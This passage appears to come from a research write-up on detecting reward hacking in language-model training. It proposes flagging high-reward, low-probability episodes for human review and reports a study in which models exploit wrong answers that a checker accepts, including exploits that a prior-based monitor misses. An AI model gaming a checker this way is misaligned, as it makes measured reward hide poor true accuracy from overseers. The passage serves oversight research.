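Checking everything takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to concentrate on behaviour with high reward and low prior probability. The prior can then be used to flag a surprising action for someone to examine, without having to block it. The flag should depend on the probability of the whole episode, because most of the silent teacher's individual tokens were unsurprising once the silence had begun.

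Some exploits would escape this check because the prior already favours them. Li and colleagues compared two ways of repairing a checker, each of which removed the same number of errors. One removed a wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers specific to single problems. At the larger learning rate, true accuracy after training differed by 38 percentage points between the two repairs, although measured reward was at least 0.97 with both. They recommend looking for wrong answers that the checker accepts and the model already tends to give across many problems. Finding these requires a source of correct answers other than the checker and the model.
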